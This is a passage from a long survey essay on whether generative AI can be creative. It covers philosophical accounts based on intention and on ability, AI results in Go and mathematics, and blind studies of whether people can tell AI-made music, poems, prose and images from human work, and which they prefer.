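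Miller also told the program to revise and manipulate the images repeatedly. If the 5,000 images came in 1,250 batches of four, and he chose one from each batch to develop further, each choice would carry 2 bits of information, for a total of 2,500 bits. That is about 200 times as much as picking one image from all 5,000, before counting any of the words he typed. So detailed, repeated prompting can add far more choices than generating new images from the same prompt and keeping the best one.

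Even so, the number of choices doesn't determine whether something is art. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp signed a porcelain urinal "R. Mutt" and submitted it to an exhibition as *Fountain*. That took only a handful of choices, yet many critics count it among the most important artworks of the century. It was art because of what Duchamp meant by those choices.

Chiang himself puts more weight on intention in an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. He calls art a concentrated form of intention, which is diluted when a small input produces a large output. He accepts the use of chance. The novelist Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination. Chiang accepts this because Dick still had to write the book, and the coins did not make him write any faster.

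This argument is only about the user. A language model that writes a 10,000-word story also picks among alternatives more than 10,000 times, so Chiang needs a separate argument to show that the model is not the artist. He holds that language requires an intention to communicate. OpenAI's ChatGPT can easily produce "I am happy to see you", but it is not happy and is not trying to tell anyone anything. Chiang compares its sentences to the dark spots on some butterflies' wings, which birds mistake for a predator's eyes.

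He adds that a sincere "I'm sorry" is valuable although millions of people have said it before. This is the best argument in the essay, and it counts against the view that creativity is only recombination. Even if sonnets and ballads are highly predictable, a person can use familiar words to tell somebody something, and statistics about the words will not capture that. The point would hold even if machines turned out to have intentions.

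### Imitations of agency

Mark Runco, a psychologist who co-wrote the 2012 article "The Standard Definition of Creativity", wrote in 2023 that AI is capable only of pseudo-creativity. Pearson and colleagues quote his view that "it makes no sense to believe that machines have intentions", though people may attribute intentions to them. If Runco is right, people who call a generator creative either haven't considered whether it has intentions or have attributed to it intentions it lacks.

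Surveys give this partial support. Pearson and colleagues cite one from 2022, by the philosopher Caterina Moruzzi, in which people rated artificial systems well below humans in both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. The survey did not establish that people first imagine an agent and then call it creative. Several philosophers also call generative AI creative while saying outright that it has no intentions, so even if they are wrong, they haven't mistaken a program for a person.

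*Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Thomson-Jones, 2026) gives the most careful recent defence of this view. Thomson-Jones holds that rule-following can be creative, because people who carry out another artist's instructions can be creative. The American artist Sol LeWitt, for example, wrote instructions for wall drawings that often left many decisions to the people who drew them. Thomson-Jones also grants that generative systems make new things and look like agents to an unprecedented degree, but holds that rule-bound work is creative only when an agent does it. Thomson-Jones argues that the rules defining generative AI model certain functions of agency but cannot produce agency itself.

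This argument avoids Lovelace's difficulty, because it applies whether someone wrote the program's rules or a network learned them. It depends on the claim that a program cannot have agency. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but a simulated chess player does play chess, so we need to know whether simulated agency would be real agency. If agency means pursuing a goal, it would be, and a program that rewrites a story after a reader complains that it is dull already has a little. If agency includes conscious desire, as the intentional agency condition requires, nobody knows how to settle the question. Thomson-Jones's argument is as strong as the case for including conscious desire.

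### What would change its defenders' minds

The arguments from sunsets, trees and spilt paint, and the "pseudo" in Runco's pseudo-creativity, all depend on intuitions about how to use the word "creative", and those intuitions can change. Pearson and colleagues found that the phrase "creative AI" rose steeply in Google's collection of published books from about 2017. They consider this inconclusive, since a writer may use the phrase to deny that creative AI exists. Another possible explanation is that "creative AI" often means AI for designers and musicians, just as "creative software" means software for them. People could also start calling sunsets creative without having learned anything new about sunsets. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, concluded that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question, not a scientific one.

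A person who writes a song can mean something by it and take responsibility for it, and on present evidence Suno can do neither. That difference matters for credit and communication whether or not people call Suno creative. But it concerns the maker's relationship to the audience, and it does not show that people and machines come up with tunes in different ways.

No song, however good, would change the minds of the view's defenders, because their case does not depend on quality, but other discoveries could. Brainard's verdict covers only contemporary AI. In a 2021 article on AI-made pictures for the Institute of Arts and Ideas, Stokes and Paul wrote only that it is "not at all clear" that such programs are agents. They had titled the article "Are Computers Creative?", but the editor gave it a firmer title. Stokes and Paul would have to reconsider if a program pursued aims that nobody had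 given it and took responsibility for what it made. Some who share their view of present systems, such as the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, think that machines might one day become conscious and so capable of intentions. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so this could happen without anyone being able to confirm it.

Chiang accepts that AI might give artists new tools, though this would not make the machine an artist. He told Erickson that machine learning might one day produce something like the electric guitar, which opened up new kinds of music without making it any easier to become a musician, but he does not expect such a tool to come from generative AI. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he compares the prospects of generative AI in creative writing to those of scanography, a niche art made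 with digital scanners.

Thomson-Jones concedes the least. In the abstract for *Rule-Bound Creativity in AI Art*, a talk on the same subject announced by the London Aesthetics Forum in 2024, Thomson-Jones said that the answer depended partly on the limits of machine learning. By 2026 the argument rested on the difference between modelling agency and having it, which no improvement in the output could remove.

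Outside philosophy, the view may be easier to give up. The music writer Holiday Kirk enjoyed "Rubberz" before Fenix Flexin admitted that he had used AI to make it. In *AI Music Is Not Art*, Kirk (2026) expects machines to produce songs with everything listeners love about music, but still refuses to call them art because they pass off the work of millions of people as one person's craft. Kirk plans never to replay such a song after falling for it, but doesn't know whether that plan would survive a really great one. Replaying it would mean that Kirk had stopped minding the machine's lack of intentions, without having learned anything new about them.

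## The view that creativity is an ability many kinds of system can have

Several philosophers and psychologists now hold that creativity does not require intentions. If they are right, Kirk could replay that song and call its maker creative without deciding what, if anything, the machine meant by it. They also do not share Hofstadter's worry, because they take a machine's success as a reason to widen the concept of creativity, not to think less of Chopin.

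### Judging the product

The simplest version of this view is the product-first approach of Teresa Amabile, a psychologist at Harvard Business School. She developed the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts rate stories, collages or poems without being told what "creative" means. The technique is based on the idea that the combined judgment of experts is the best measure of how creative a product is (Baer and McKool, 2014, *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*). In 2020 Amabile similarly defined the creativity of AI as the production of highly novel yet appropriate outputs by autonomous machines. She added that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from" (quoted in Pearson and colleagues).

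Amabile's use of expert ratings is a sensible way to compare songs, but a good work need not have a creative maker, as with Gaut's example of spilled paint. Amabile could answer that her experts rate only the works. Someone who wants to know whether Suno, and not just its ballad, is creative would then need another theory.

Psychologists also test people's creativity directly. The Torrance Tests include tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object or guessing the consequences of a strange event. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan reports a study that gave the verbal tests to 24 undergraduates and, in eight separate sessions, to GPT-4. In its best session, GPT-4 matched or beat the best student on fluency, flexibility and originality. Langland-Hassan thinks anyone who still denies that GPT-4 is creative must take the awkward position that the tests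 are either invalid or valid only for people.

Neither answer is as awkward as he suggests. A list of uses for a brick may be a good sign of other talents in a student but not in a program. Baer and McKool also wrote, long before GPT-4, that such tests have little validity even for people.

### Tuned guitars and Neil Young

Langland-Hassan, a philosopher at the University of Cincinnati, has a better argument, about successes that are neither intended nor lucky. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the strings harmonise. Training tunes a network's parameters in a similar way, so it is no accident when the network produces a good picture or verse. He says that genes and experience have likewise tuned the songwriter Neil Young to write songs in his own style.

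Young's own description of his work fits this well. He sits down and plays, but "As soon as I start thinking, I quit", he told an interviewer. He begins again when an idea arrives from nowhere. Paul Simon avoids deciding what a song should say because he finds that the lines he plans are predictable and come from television or the newspaper.

Their testimony, like McCartney's experience with "Yesterday", counts against any theory that requires a songwriter to plan each line, although Young still chooses what to keep. The comparison with the guitar is slightly awkward, because someone tuned it to get that chord. Langland-Hassan can reply that engineers tune a network without knowing which songs or pictures it will produce.

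He does think something may be missing, because we want to know what a work expresses about the individual who made it, and a system trained on nearly everything has no obvious point of view. He suggests that models trained on small, carefully chosen collections might give a stronger impression of one.

### Signs of an ability

Pearson and colleagues build on the idea of tuning but find it too loose, because a system might produce something beautiful once by luck, or keep producing the same thing forever. We would not call a machine creative if it made one painting and broke down. So they define creativity as an ability, meaning that the system is organised so that it could produce new, valuable and surprising things again, and not at random.

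We cannot see this organisation directly, so we infer it from signs, none of which is essential. Here are five, applied to Suno and Neil Young.

| Sign | Suno | Neil Young |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated success | A competent song for nearly every prompt | Dozens of albums since the 1960s |
| Controlled unpredictability | A different song each time for the same prompt, usually in the requested style | Folk, hard rock, electronic and rockabilly records |
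| Stated intentions | None of its own | Sometimes: he wrote "Ohio" in protest at the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970 |
| Design | Engineers built it to make songs | None |
| Responsiveness | Changes the song when a user changes the prompt | Stops when he finds himself forcing a song |

Neil Young succeeds less consistently than the AI music generator Suno. In 1983 his record company sued him for making albums that did not sound like Neil Young, which counts in his favour as a sign of unpredictability. Suno can change style faster, but it does so when a user asks, while Young did so against his record company's wishes.

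A chatbot's stated intentions are unreliable. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 why it had written a poem as it had, its list of reasons included its choice of an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB. Songwriters also invent explanations afterwards, but Young's account of "Ohio" agrees with the song, which names Nixon and counts the four dead.

A maker can also have creative ability without repeated success. Emily Brontë published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but she planned it and overcame obstacles in writing it, so Pearson and colleagues think we can be confident that she could have written another good one. The signs suggest that Suno has an ability to make varied, competent songs. Whether that is creative ability depends on how valuable and surprising the songs are, and to assess that we again need judges like Amabile's.

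### Objections to the ability account

Someone who says that a system has an ability is also predicting that it will succeed again, and that prediction can fail, as it would for Gaut's clumsy visitor. This view therefore does more than change the meaning of a word, though the objection that it only does that has some force. Pearson and colleagues want a theory that fits how people talk, and cite the spread of the phrase "creative AI" in print, so on their approach machines could become creative because people started talking differently.

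How a system works inside poses a harder problem for the ability account. Pearson and colleagues write that people would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it could explain nothing. If someone opened the box and found a dead composer's unpublished nocturnes and a spring that released them one at a time, we would no longer call it creative. The ability account can allow for this, because repeated success is only evidence about what is inside, and it can mislead. But its defenders then need to say what kind of internal organisation counts as creative, and so far they have said little beyond what it must be able to produce.

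Langland-Hassan thinks that we praise creative people because we like praising artists and see no sense in praising flukes, so calling something creative need not always be praise. Pearson and colleagues keep only approval, which is weaker than praise. We can approve of a system that tends to give us good new things without thinking that it deserves anything. Requiring only approval seems right and loses little, because we can still say separately that Young deserves credit for "Ohio".

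They also count evolution as creative, because it has long produced new forms and adapted them to obstacles. They require a creative process to be "goal-directed", but they use the term to mean "not random", so natural selection qualifies even though evolution has no goals. This is a minor problem for their view, since people already call evolution creative.

Snowflakes are a bigger problem for this view. Clouds produce billions of intricate, beautiful crystals, each a little different, and not purely by chance. A defender can say that snowflakes are all variations on a six-sided pattern, so the next one surprises nobody, and that a cloud does not adapt when a crystal turns out badly. That is a good answer, but a critic can use it against Suno as well, since its thousands of pleasant ballads are each new note for note but much like the last.

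### Historical creativity, from Go to mathematics

Many people who accept that machines are creative in this modest way add that they produce only everyday novelty. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that the outputs of language-model agents are creative, though not at the most sophisticated levels. In Boden's terms, the machines would have personal but not historical creativity.

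The usual example of machine creativity is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but he changed his mind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

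The company put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. A low probability alone doesn't show that the move was creative, since most terrible moves are improbable too. The way AlphaGo chose it also matters. One network, trained at first on experts' games, proposed plausible moves, and another estimated who would win from a given position. The program had also played itself many thousands of times, and it searched ahead, so it could prefer a move that the experts it had learned from would hardly ever have made. The music producer Rick Rubin, whom Langland-Hassan quotes, attributed the move to AlphaGo having learned Go from scratch, without three thousand years of tradition, but the program that learned that way was a later one, AlphaGo Zero.

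In 1998 Boden wrote that a program would vindicate AI creativity if its ideas at first perplexed or repelled us and then persuaded us of their value. Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, comes close to this. Langland-Hassan also cites a 2023 study which found that human players' moves became better and more varied after programs like AlphaGo appeared.

Mathematics is a stricter test, because a proof that settles an open problem is new in history by definition. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics, so the proof is a good example of what Boden called combining.

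On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 open problems and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, or roughly one for every seventeen problems tried. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. Solving this many problems counts as an ability if the standard is repeated success.

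One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each giving the difference between two unknown numbers on a clock with p hours. According to the conjecture, if p is large enough, then even when some choice of numbers satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Attempts to prove it relied on codes, which write down an answer so repetitively that a checker can test it by reading a few places.

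Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the proof that night. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some alien craziness". She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

Her description became calmer as she studied it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, by the end of October she was presenting it as a new construction that she called "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is old, and attempts based on it had got stuck. So the alien object had a familiar part, as new human ideas usually do once people understand them. It is no less creative for that, because experts had known the code for years without finding the construction.

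Some sceptics have again raised the standard for what counts as creative. Hassabis calls AlphaGo's move 37 a glimpse of creativity and thinks true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go. *The link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the "Einstein test" he proposed in June, which is whether a system could discover relativity from the evidence Einstein had. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) is impatient with the "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each success by naming something else that would really impress them.

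Hassabis's tests should be taken seriously, because posing a problem and solving it are different achievements. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread, and he put the proof aside after a few attempts. Anthropic's models, working with the company's researcher Levent Alpöge, proved it in November 2026. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) objects to treating mathematics as a checklist of famous problems. A reader who agrees can accept every such proof and still think that Riemann did the most creative part. But hardly any mathematician has posed a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, and hardly any songwriter has founded a style, so a standard this high cannot show that people are creative and machines are not.

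### What proofs can tell us about songs

The proofs refute a common argument against song generators, that a system trained on existing human work can never go beyond it. They do not show that Suno goes beyond it, because music has no equivalent of the formal checks available in mathematics. Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, can accept or reject an argument regardless of who made it, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate. Developers can use these verdicts, like wins at Go, to train a system and discard its failures, so it can try strange things with little risk.

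No program can judge a ballad this way. Engineers could train a generator on listeners' ratings, but this would mostly reward the kinds of songs listeners already liked, and Schoenberg's music of 1908 would have scored badly. In his chapter, written in late 2023, Langland-Hassan left open whether AI would ever break new ground in the arts as it had in Go, and the hits of 2026 have not settled the question.

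Even in mathematics, a proof checker can certify only part of what people value. Lean could verify that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was correct, but it could not determine whether the new code was natural or whether a better proof might use a simpler code, as Moshkovitz suspected. She had to spend weeks working through the proof with colleagues to judge that.

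## Whether people can tell machine work from human work, and which they prefer

No automatic test can measure how good a machine-made song, poem or picture is, so researchers have to ask people. Most use blind judgment, in which people judge a work without knowing who or what made it. Some researchers ask people to guess whether the maker was a person or a machine, and others ask how much they like the work. These questions measure different things, since a reader might identify the machine's poem every time and still prefer it.

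### The 97% figure

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos, working for Deezer, played three tracks, two of them fully AI-made, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether each one was fully AI-made. Wendel announced for Deezer that 97% of people could not tell the difference. In 2026 BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still reported that only 3% of listeners can.

The 97 percent figure depends on a harsh scoring rule. Anyone who got only two of the three tracks right counted as having failed, according to O'Brien's article in The Verge, *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. People who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right only one time in eight, so seven in eight would fail.

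| Tracks right | Share of coin-tossers | Result under Deezer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | Fail |
| 1 | 37.5% | Fail |
| 2 | 37.5% | Fail |
| 3 | 12.5% | Pass |

A failure rate of 97% is less dramatic than it sounds, because people guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. It is still worse than chance. Guessing would have given about 1,125 of the 9,000 people a perfect score, but only about 270 got one, which is too big a gap to be bad luck.

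One possible reason is that some people answered "don't know", though Deezer's announcement does not specify whether Ipsos allowed that answer. Another possible reason is that people assume music is human-made unless something sounds wrong. Two of the three tracks were AI-made, so someone who assumed all three were human-made would get only one right and fail.

O'Brien got the tracks from Deezer and repeated the test with ten people. One of them got everything right, and 13 of the 30 individual guesses (43%) were correct, compared with about 15 expected from coin-tossing. Several people told him they had wrongly called one song real because it was so terrible and so obviously AI that they suspected a trap.

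The choice of tracks is a more serious weakness. All three were rock, and the human one was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Testing 9,000 people precisely measures how the public reacts to those three recordings but gives very little information about AI music in general. Another three tracks might have produced a quite different result.

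### Songs in pairs

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, used more songs and a better design. They collected songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, and songs by independent musicians from a 2019 collection, made before Suno existed. Each listener heard four pairs of one AI song and one human song. Two pairs were random, so a pop song might be paired with heavy metal. In the other two, the songs shared a genre and a program that compares recordings had scored them as very similar.

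The researchers used a fifth pair to check that people were paying attention. It consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song identified in its first line as not a human song. Of the 653 people who logged in, the researchers kept the 308 who knew the Beethoven, answered that pair correctly and had not heard any of the other songs before.

When listeners named one song in a random pair as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. In similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% when the songs had lyrics. These percentages leave out the answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI-made (20% of answers), that neither was (16%) or that they couldn't decide (7%). If those count as misses, listeners found the AI song only 34% of the time. In about 43% of all answers they mistook a human's song for a machine's,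 by naming the wrong song or calling both AI-made.

Similar songs were probably easier to tell apart because two similar pop songs leave little to compare except how each was made, while a listener who hears heavy metal after a pop song mostly notices the difference in style. But the finding is uncertain because there were only ten similar pairs. When Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for some pairs being harder than others, the advantage of similar pairs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10).

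Among listeners who explained their choices, those who answered correctly were more likely to mention the voice, the sound or the technical quality of the recording. One noticed a noise at the end of each word that they recognized from AI-made videos. Another heard a singer who never moved between head voice and chest voice. These are mostly faults in the audio that would disappear if a human sang the same song. So the test may have measured how well Suno produces a recording more than how well it writes a song. The audience at the Oregon concert in 1997 had no such clues about EMI's music, because Winifred Kerner played all three pieces on the piano.

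Allowing for other differences between listeners, more than ten years of playing an instrument multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.5, and knowing about AI music services multiplied them by about 2.4. Older listeners did worse.

Results like these also depend on the generator. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports that listeners who were told nothing about the composer rated Suno's songs 3.64 on average for sounding human, against 2.88 for songs from a rival generator, Stable Audio. Scientific American noted that a more advanced Suno model was already available when Figueiredo and colleagues released their results. Listeners would probably find today's songs harder to identify as AI-made.

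There is less evidence about which songs people prefer when they aren't told who or what made them. Figueiredo and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Grötschla and colleagues generated AI songs from the descriptive tags of human songs, such as genre and mood. Listeners generally preferred the AI songs. The human songs came from the same collection of independent musicians, so the experiment shows that listeners can prefer AI songs to those of amateurs and little-known professionals, but it did not test AI songs against hits.

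### Trained musicians

Musicians are sometimes better than other listeners at telling machine-made music from human music. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) describes a 2023 blind test of 117 people by Ferreira and colleagues, in which musicians and frequent listeners to classical music were significantly more accurate than the other participants.

Two later tests suggest the opposite. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, listeners with at least three years of conservatory-level training did about as well as chance on AI-made excerpts and misjudged most of the human ones. The AI-made music came from a small generator that imitated a personal style. The test also included pieces that people and AI had composed together, which made the task more complicated than choosing between human and machine.

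*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) compared an excerpt by Beethoven with one by a new composing program. Among twenty people with at least eleven years of musical education, nine took the Beethoven for the human piece, nine took the program's, and two were unsure. This is weak evidence that even experts can't tell the two apart, though the paper presents it as strong, because an even split among the eighteen who chose is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 74%. The test also used only one excerpt of each kind, and the people who ran it had built the program.

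### Poems

The best-known test of poetry is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2024, to write short poems in the style of each poet, and used the first five it produced for each.

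In the first experiment, 1,634 people each judged which of the ten poems for one poet were written by a human. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. With so many judgments, chance can't explain the shortfall, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas about what AI poems look like. When they explained their answers, they made 144 complaints that a human poem didn't make sense and 29 that an AI poem didn't. Greater confidence went with slightly lower accuracy.

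In the second experiment, Porter and Machery asked 696 new participants to rate ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. They told one group that famous poets had written all ten poems, told a second group that an AI program had, and told a third group nothing. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the group told that the poems were by AI gave ratings about 0.8 points lower than the group told that they were by poets. Yet across all three groups, readers rated the five poems ChatGPT had written about one point higher than the five by people, and every AI poem scored higher than every human one.

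Readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher than the famous poets' on thirteen of the fourteen qualities. Ratings for the other quality, originality, did not differ significantly. The standard definition of creativity requires both originality and value, and readers found ChatGPT's poems more valuable but not more original.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the fifty AI poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He thought them dreadful, with hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase. He also found that ChatGPT hadn't written all of them. One "Chaucer" poem was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines left out, and the first stanza of one "Dickinson" poem was Emily Dickinson's own. A reader who recognized those lines and called the poems human would have been marked wrong.

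Davis mainly objects that the two sets of poems are easy to separate. Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems were in regular metre and four-line stanzas, rhyming either in pairs of lines or in alternate lines. He proposed attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of those two rhyme schemes. This rule classifies about 88% of the poems correctly. Davis devised it after seeing them, but it also correctly identified 85% of the poems in an anthology of 702 human poems as human. He expects that readers who first saw five examples of each kind would score very high, though he did not test this.

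Most of Porter and Machery's readers knew little about poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year at most, and two-thirds were not familiar at all with the poet they judged. More experienced readers did no better, but the sample had so few regular readers that we can conclude little about critics or poets. Someone who had written sonnets would probably have noticed that the AI imitations of Whitman kept rhyming, though Whitman was a pioneer of free verse.

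The ratings also depend on the choice of poems. The second experiment used human poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Lasky, and AI imitations of the other five poets, so readers never compared a poet with an imitation of the same poet. The Eliot poem was a 1915 satire on a newspaper that no longer exists. Davis suspects that more popular poets, such as Tennyson, Kipling and Robert Frost, would have done better. He agrees with Porter and Machery that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and he allows that liking cheerful, shallow poems may be perfectly reasonable.

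Despite his objection, Porter and Machery's finding that general readers preferred ChatGPT's verse to Eliot's is true of those readers and those poems, however poor the verse. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards described giving his students poems without the poets' names. They praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and sneered at John Donne, D. H. Lawrence and Gerard Manley Hopkins. Readers who didn't know who wrote a poem were disagreeing with critics long before ChatGPT.

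### Prose

The clearest comparison of expert and ordinary readers comes from a study of prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. Writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes and leading language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then chose the better of two passages shown side by side, without knowing who or what had written them.

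When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, expert readers with creative-writing training preferred the human passage about 83% of the time. Ordinary readers did not share that preference. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by continuing its training on one author's complete works. After that, the experts preferred the machine's passage about 62% of the time.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that marked the text as machine-written, such as frequent clichés. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages written before fine-tuning and 3% of those written after. GPT-4 was prompted to imitate Hofstadter but not fine-tuned on his books, which may also explain why he thought the result sounded nothing like him.

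In a 2026 follow-up, Chakrabarty and colleagues interviewed the expert writers after they had learned whether the passages they chose were human or machine work. Some lost confidence in their own taste and began to question what good writing is. The machine's result is a considerable achievement, but the experiment compared one imitation with another. The human writers were assigned to write in another author's style, and that author's own work was not included. A 450-word passage also doesn't show whether a writer can sustain a plot or a character through a novel.

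### Pictures

In autumn 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran an "AI Art Turing Test" in which he posted 50 pictures and asked his readers which ones people had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the full set of responses from 11,123 people. The median score was 60%, or 30 out of 50. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in ten.

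Alexander had made the test hard on purpose. The 24 human pictures were well-regarded works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustrations. The 26 AI pictures came from people who make AI art, and he left out any with obvious defects, such as garbled text or malformed hands. The most common strategy was to look for small errors, and the people who used it scored about 62%. Those who assumed that good or creative art must be human scored about 59%.

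Results for individual pictures varied widely around the average. Only 9% of respondents, excluding those who chose it as their favourite, thought a person had made *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture. For *Paris Scene*, also AI-made, the figure was 83%, and it was the third most common answer when Alexander asked which picture people were most certain was human. So people recognised some AI pictures almost at once but were confidently wrong about others.

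Knowing about art helped a little. People with almost no familiarity with human art scored 59.0%, while those who called it their job or greatest passion and considered themselves experts scored 66.9%, a difference of about four pictures on the 50-picture test. People who regularly make or criticise AI images scored 64.9%.

AI pictures made up 55.6% of people's favourites, slightly more than their share of the test. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and most of them believed a person had made it. All of this comes from readers of one blog, who are probably more interested in AI than most people. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (Grassini and Koivisto, 2024) describes a more conventional experiment, in which 201 people judged 40 images. They also liked the AI images more and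 could not reliably tell which they were.

In a smaller test, accuracy depended on how people saw the images. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, showed images from DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, to 46 Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science. The students identified the AI picture 75% of the time when it appeared beside a human one. When they saw one image at a time and had to decide whether a machine had made it, they were right 46% of the time.

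Gajewska suggests that pairs are easier because people can look for the picture that seems less ideal. People also did better with pairs of similar songs, which fits this explanation. But there were only five pairs and three single images, and the two formats used different pictures, so the format may not be the only cause. One pair set Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* beside DALL-E 2's reworking of it. The students got it right 93.5% of the time, but many may have recognised the famous painting. By contrast, 78% wrongly thought that a person had made the single image of a melancholy golden retriever in a diner, in the style of Edward Hopper.

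The students also rated how much they liked four pictures, and the average ratings for AI and human work were almost equal. Their favourite was the AI picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which scored 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for a seventeenth-century painting of an art collection by Willem van Haecht. In the other comparison, the human picture scored higher. Four pictures are far too few to show that people value the two kinds of art equally.

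### What it means when people cannot tell

Judges may score near 50% because the works are alike or because the judges miss the differences. Porter and Machery's readers could not tell the AI poems from the human ones, but a rule about stanzas and rhymes could separate them. Deezer's software can detect generated tracks that people in the company's own survey took for human work. In both cases the works differed, but the judges didn't know what to look or listen for. That explanation fits Chakrabarty and colleagues' results less well, because detection software mostly missed the prose from their fine-tuned models and trained writers preferred it.

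Which judges to trust depends on the question. Ordinary listeners are the right people to ask whether a generated song will please ordinary listeners. People who know the best human work well should judge whether a machine can match it, as Amabile's method of expert rating assumes. Experts do not always notice more, but before the researchers fine-tuned the model, they chose the human prose much more often than ordinary readers did. A test that uses only casual readers can't detect qualities that only careful readers notice, so its result isn't evidence that those qualities are missing or unimportant.

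Short excerpts favour the machine because they can hide weaknesses in the whole. Cope's simplest chorales, which EMI built by joining fragments smoothly, had no overall direction, but nobody would notice that in two bars. Likewise, a page that could have come from a good novel doesn't show whether the whole book would have any direction. None of the tests of prose or poetry above had people spend time with a long work, return to it, or say a year later whether they still cared for it.

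The choice of samples can decide the result of a test. In 2021 Köbis and Mossink published a test of poems by GPT-2, an early language model. Readers could tell its poems from human ones when the poems were chosen at random, but not when people had first picked out the best. The people who choose the best output contribute some of its quality, as Bennett Miller did for his gallery exhibition. Jason Allen has said that he went through at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, so a test using that picture would partly measure his contribution.

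The results also depend on which human samples researchers choose. A song generator that beats unknown musicians might lose to famous ones, and ChatGPT's poems might have done worse against Kipling's than against Eliot's. Porter and Machery avoided choosing among the AI poems by taking the first five each time, which makes ChatGPT's success with those readers more impressive. Most of the generators in these tests are several years old, so the results probably understate how hard it has become to recognise machine work.

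Even with these limits, many people in blind tests enjoy machine work as much as human work, or more. This is good evidence that the works have value for those people, and against the view that a machine's poem or picture could never move an audience. It is weaker evidence about human creativity, because blind tests compare finished works, and very different processes can produce similar ones, as Deep Blue's and Kasparov's did in chess.

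Blind tests also hide who made a work, which matters to Ted Chiang. A friend's apology and the same words from ChatGPT would score alike in such a test.

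## How beliefs about the maker change judgments of quality and originality

Outside experiments, people usually have some idea of who made a song, whether from a name on the screen, a friend or their own guess. Researchers have two ways of studying how such beliefs affect judgment.

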